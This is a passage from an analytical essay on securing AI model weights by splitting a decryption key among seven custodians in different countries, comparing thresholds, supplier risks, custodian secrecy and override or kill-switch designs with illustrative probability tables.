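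A custodian could also destroy the share rather than surrender it. The group would then lose one share. In its early guidelines, Tor similarly told operators to shut down a server rather than tamper with it. *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* recommends contracts that bind custodians to agreed conditions for release. A contract can't overrule a court, but it would give a custodian a clear reason to refuse an official who asked for the share without a court order.

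The developer is an easier target for a court in country A. The court could order it to copy the weights from a running machine, just as the English court in the Oasis case gave its order to the company that could direct the signers.

Suppose a war or a pandemic puts three custodians out of reach. Machines already running the model can continue, but the remaining four custodians can't approve a new machine. If a power failure wiped the machines' memory, the model could be unavailable until a fifth custodian could be reached. In a similar emergency, IANA's staff would drill open the officers' boxes, which works only because the operator has everything it needs on site.

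Intelsat had a gentler rule for deadlocks. If members couldn't agree on certain important decisions within 60 days, the votes required beyond those of the United States fell from 12.5 percent to 8.5 percent. A designer could imitate this by putting an eighth share in a device that releases it after 60 days without a decision. Four custodians could then combine it with their own shares to decrypt the weights.

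But secret sharing can't enforce a time delay. The bitcoin network enforces the delay on Liquid's recovery keys, while here only the device would. Anyone who broke into the device would have a share from the first day, and the threshold would in effect be 5 of 8. A safer option is for each custodian to appoint a deputy in the same country with access to the share. The country counts would stay the same, but attackers would have a second person to bribe in each country.

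### Counting the countries again

With seven independent custodians in seven countries, it takes five countries to reach the threshold and three to block it. The table shows what happens when the custodians share a supplier or the developer keeps another way to access the weights. As before, it assumes that a government can use or freeze anything under its authority.

| Arrangement | Countries needed to get the weights | Countries needed to stop all use |
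|---|---|---|
| Seven independent custodians | 5 | 3 |
| Two custodians use a cloud company based in an eighth country | 4 | 2 |
| Custodians F and G use a cloud company based in country A | 3 | 1 |
| All seven install updates from one software supplier | 1 | 1 |
| The developer in country A keeps an emergency override | 1 | 3, including A |
| The developer in country A keeps an unencrypted working copy | 1 | 3, including A |

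In the third row, country A can reach its own custodian's share and the two in the cloud, even though nobody has moved and no custodian has changed nationality. With three shares, A can block every request and needs only two more countries to decrypt.

Shared software is worse, because a malicious update could copy or delete all seven shares. An attacker who broke into the supplier wouldn't need any government's help. If no more than four custodians use one supplier's software, that supplier can't expose the key. Preventing it from blocking the key lowers the limit to two, so seven custodians would need at least four suppliers. The machines that run the model have a similar problem. Gekker and colleagues point out that even the most advanced enclaves depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

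With an override, the developer could still run the model if all six foreign custodians withheld their shares, unless country A also refused. An unencrypted working copy has the same effect, and a thief who takes it doesn't need the encrypted file. Machines running the model after an approved request also contain usable weights, so the figure of five countries applies only to weights in storage.

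The counts also leave out who controls the data centers. If they were all in country A, its government could turn the model off without using any key shares. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading frontier model, and cut off allied countries as a side effect. The custodians' power to approve a request would be more useful if there were encrypted copies of the weights, and machines that can run the model, in several countries.

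Alliances further reduce the number of independent parties needed to block or approve a request. If countries B, C and D share intelligence closely enough to act together, they can block every request and need only two others to decrypt. Sanctions rule out some combinations of countries, because custodians need equipment and payment from abroad. Slow connections hardly matter when there are only a few requests a year.

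### Thresholds of three, five and six

The next table compares three thresholds for the same seven custodians over one year, using invented probabilities. Each custodian has a 2 percent chance of losing its share to an ordinary thief, a 30 percent chance of giving in to a determined state, and a 5 percent chance of accidentally destroying the share or disappearing with it. The table also assumes that the custodians fail independently and that nobody replaces a share during the year.

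| Threshold | Countries to reach it | Countries to block | Chance a thief gets enough shares | Chance a state gets enough shares | Chance the key is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 3 | 5 | 1 in 3,800 | 35% | 1 in 166,000 |
| 5 of 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 in 15 million | 2.9% | 1 in 270 |
| 6 of 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 0.4% | 1 in 23 |

A threshold of three of seven is a good choice for something that must never be lost, but a state would have about a one-in-three chance of getting the weights. A threshold of five reduces that chance to about one in 35. A threshold of six is even safer against theft, but the custodians would probably lose the key within a few decades, and any two countries could block its use.

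If the custodians tested every share monthly and replaced any that were missing, the yearly chance of losing the key would fall to about 1 in 230 for a 6-of-7 key and about 1 in 33,000 for a 5-of-7 key. A 6-of-7 key with monthly tests would therefore be roughly as safe from loss as a 5-of-7 key with no tests.

The figures for ordinary thieves leave out common-cause failures. If a flaw in shared equipment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing every share, the chance of theft would be about 1 in 800 for a threshold of three and about 1 in 1,000 for a threshold of five or six.

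### Public or secret custodians

IANA publishes the names and countries of its representatives, and most of Tor's operators are easy to identify. Coinbase keeps its vault locations confidential. An arrangement for weights could follow either approach.

If the custodians' names are kept secret, an attacker has to identify them before bribing or threatening them. Secrecy also protects their families. But the developer, the equipment suppliers and the custodians would each know some of the names, and a capable intelligence service might learn the rest.

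Publishing the names lets outsiders check whether the custodians are independent. Suppose secrecy reduces a state's chance of corrupting each custodian from 30 percent to 20 percent. With a threshold of five, its chance of getting the weights falls from 2.9 percent to about 0.5 percent. But if secrecy hides that three custodians work for one company, and the state has a 20 percent chance of getting all three shares through that company, its chance of getting the weights rises to 3.6 percent. Publishing the names would then have been safer, provided someone noticed the shared employer.

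A compromise is to publish each custodian's name, country, employer and equipment supplier, but keep the device's location and travel dates confidential. This still leaves seven people exposed to threats, so the developer would have to pay for their protection, ideally through a fund it couldn't cut off.

### Volunteers or institutions

Volunteers such as IANA's officers have no employer who can order them to approve a request, and they can resign in protest without giving up much. But a private person has few defenses against an intelligence service, may be hard to reach at night, and will eventually retire or die.

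An institution such as a university, a central bank or a court can provide guards, lawyers and staff who are always on call. It can also divide its share among several employees, so that no one person can sell it. *Condition-Triggered Cryptographic Asset Control via Dormant Authorization Paths* recommends this kind of internal division, along with auditable logs. However, institutions usually obey their governments, and a new director or a new law could change how the share is used even if the custodian stays the same.

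Forethought gives the shares to governments themselves. No foreign court could easily compel them, and they have the means to protect a share. But a government can trade its approval for concessions such as a defense agreement or lower tariffs, and its policy may change after an election. Governments suit founders who worry most about theft, and volunteers suit those who worry most about a coalition of governments directing the custodians. Mixing the two would make it less likely that a single weakness could compromise the five custodians needed to reach the threshold, provided that no more than four of the seven were of one kind.

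### An override or none

The case for an override is strongest if people come to depend on the model. If it helped run hospitals or power grids, a week without a fifth custodian could lead to deaths. An override would also protect against permanent loss. In the table, the chance of that is about 1 in 270 a year for a 5-of-7 key that nobody checks.

The override becomes the easiest way to get the weights. If it had even a 1 percent chance of being stolen or misused in a year, the chance of theft would rise from 1 in 15 million to about 1 in 100. A government that wanted the weights would ignore the foreign custodians and go to the developer. The developer may not need an override to recover from a loss, because it can retrain the model if it keeps the data and code. Services that depend on the model could keep an older or less capable one as a backup.

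An override that can only stop the model is easier to defend. In Forethought's plan, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers. Decrypting the weights would take six of the nine members, but apparently any one of them could shut down the machines using the weights. The switches would still work after decryption, when the shares no longer protect the weights, but any founder, or anyone who hacked a founder's switch, could interrupt the service for everybody.

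Forethought suspects that the United States wouldn't accept such switches, and offers a variant in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. One founder could then reduce the project's computing power but not end the project. But a country that had seized the weights could still run them on the remaining chips.
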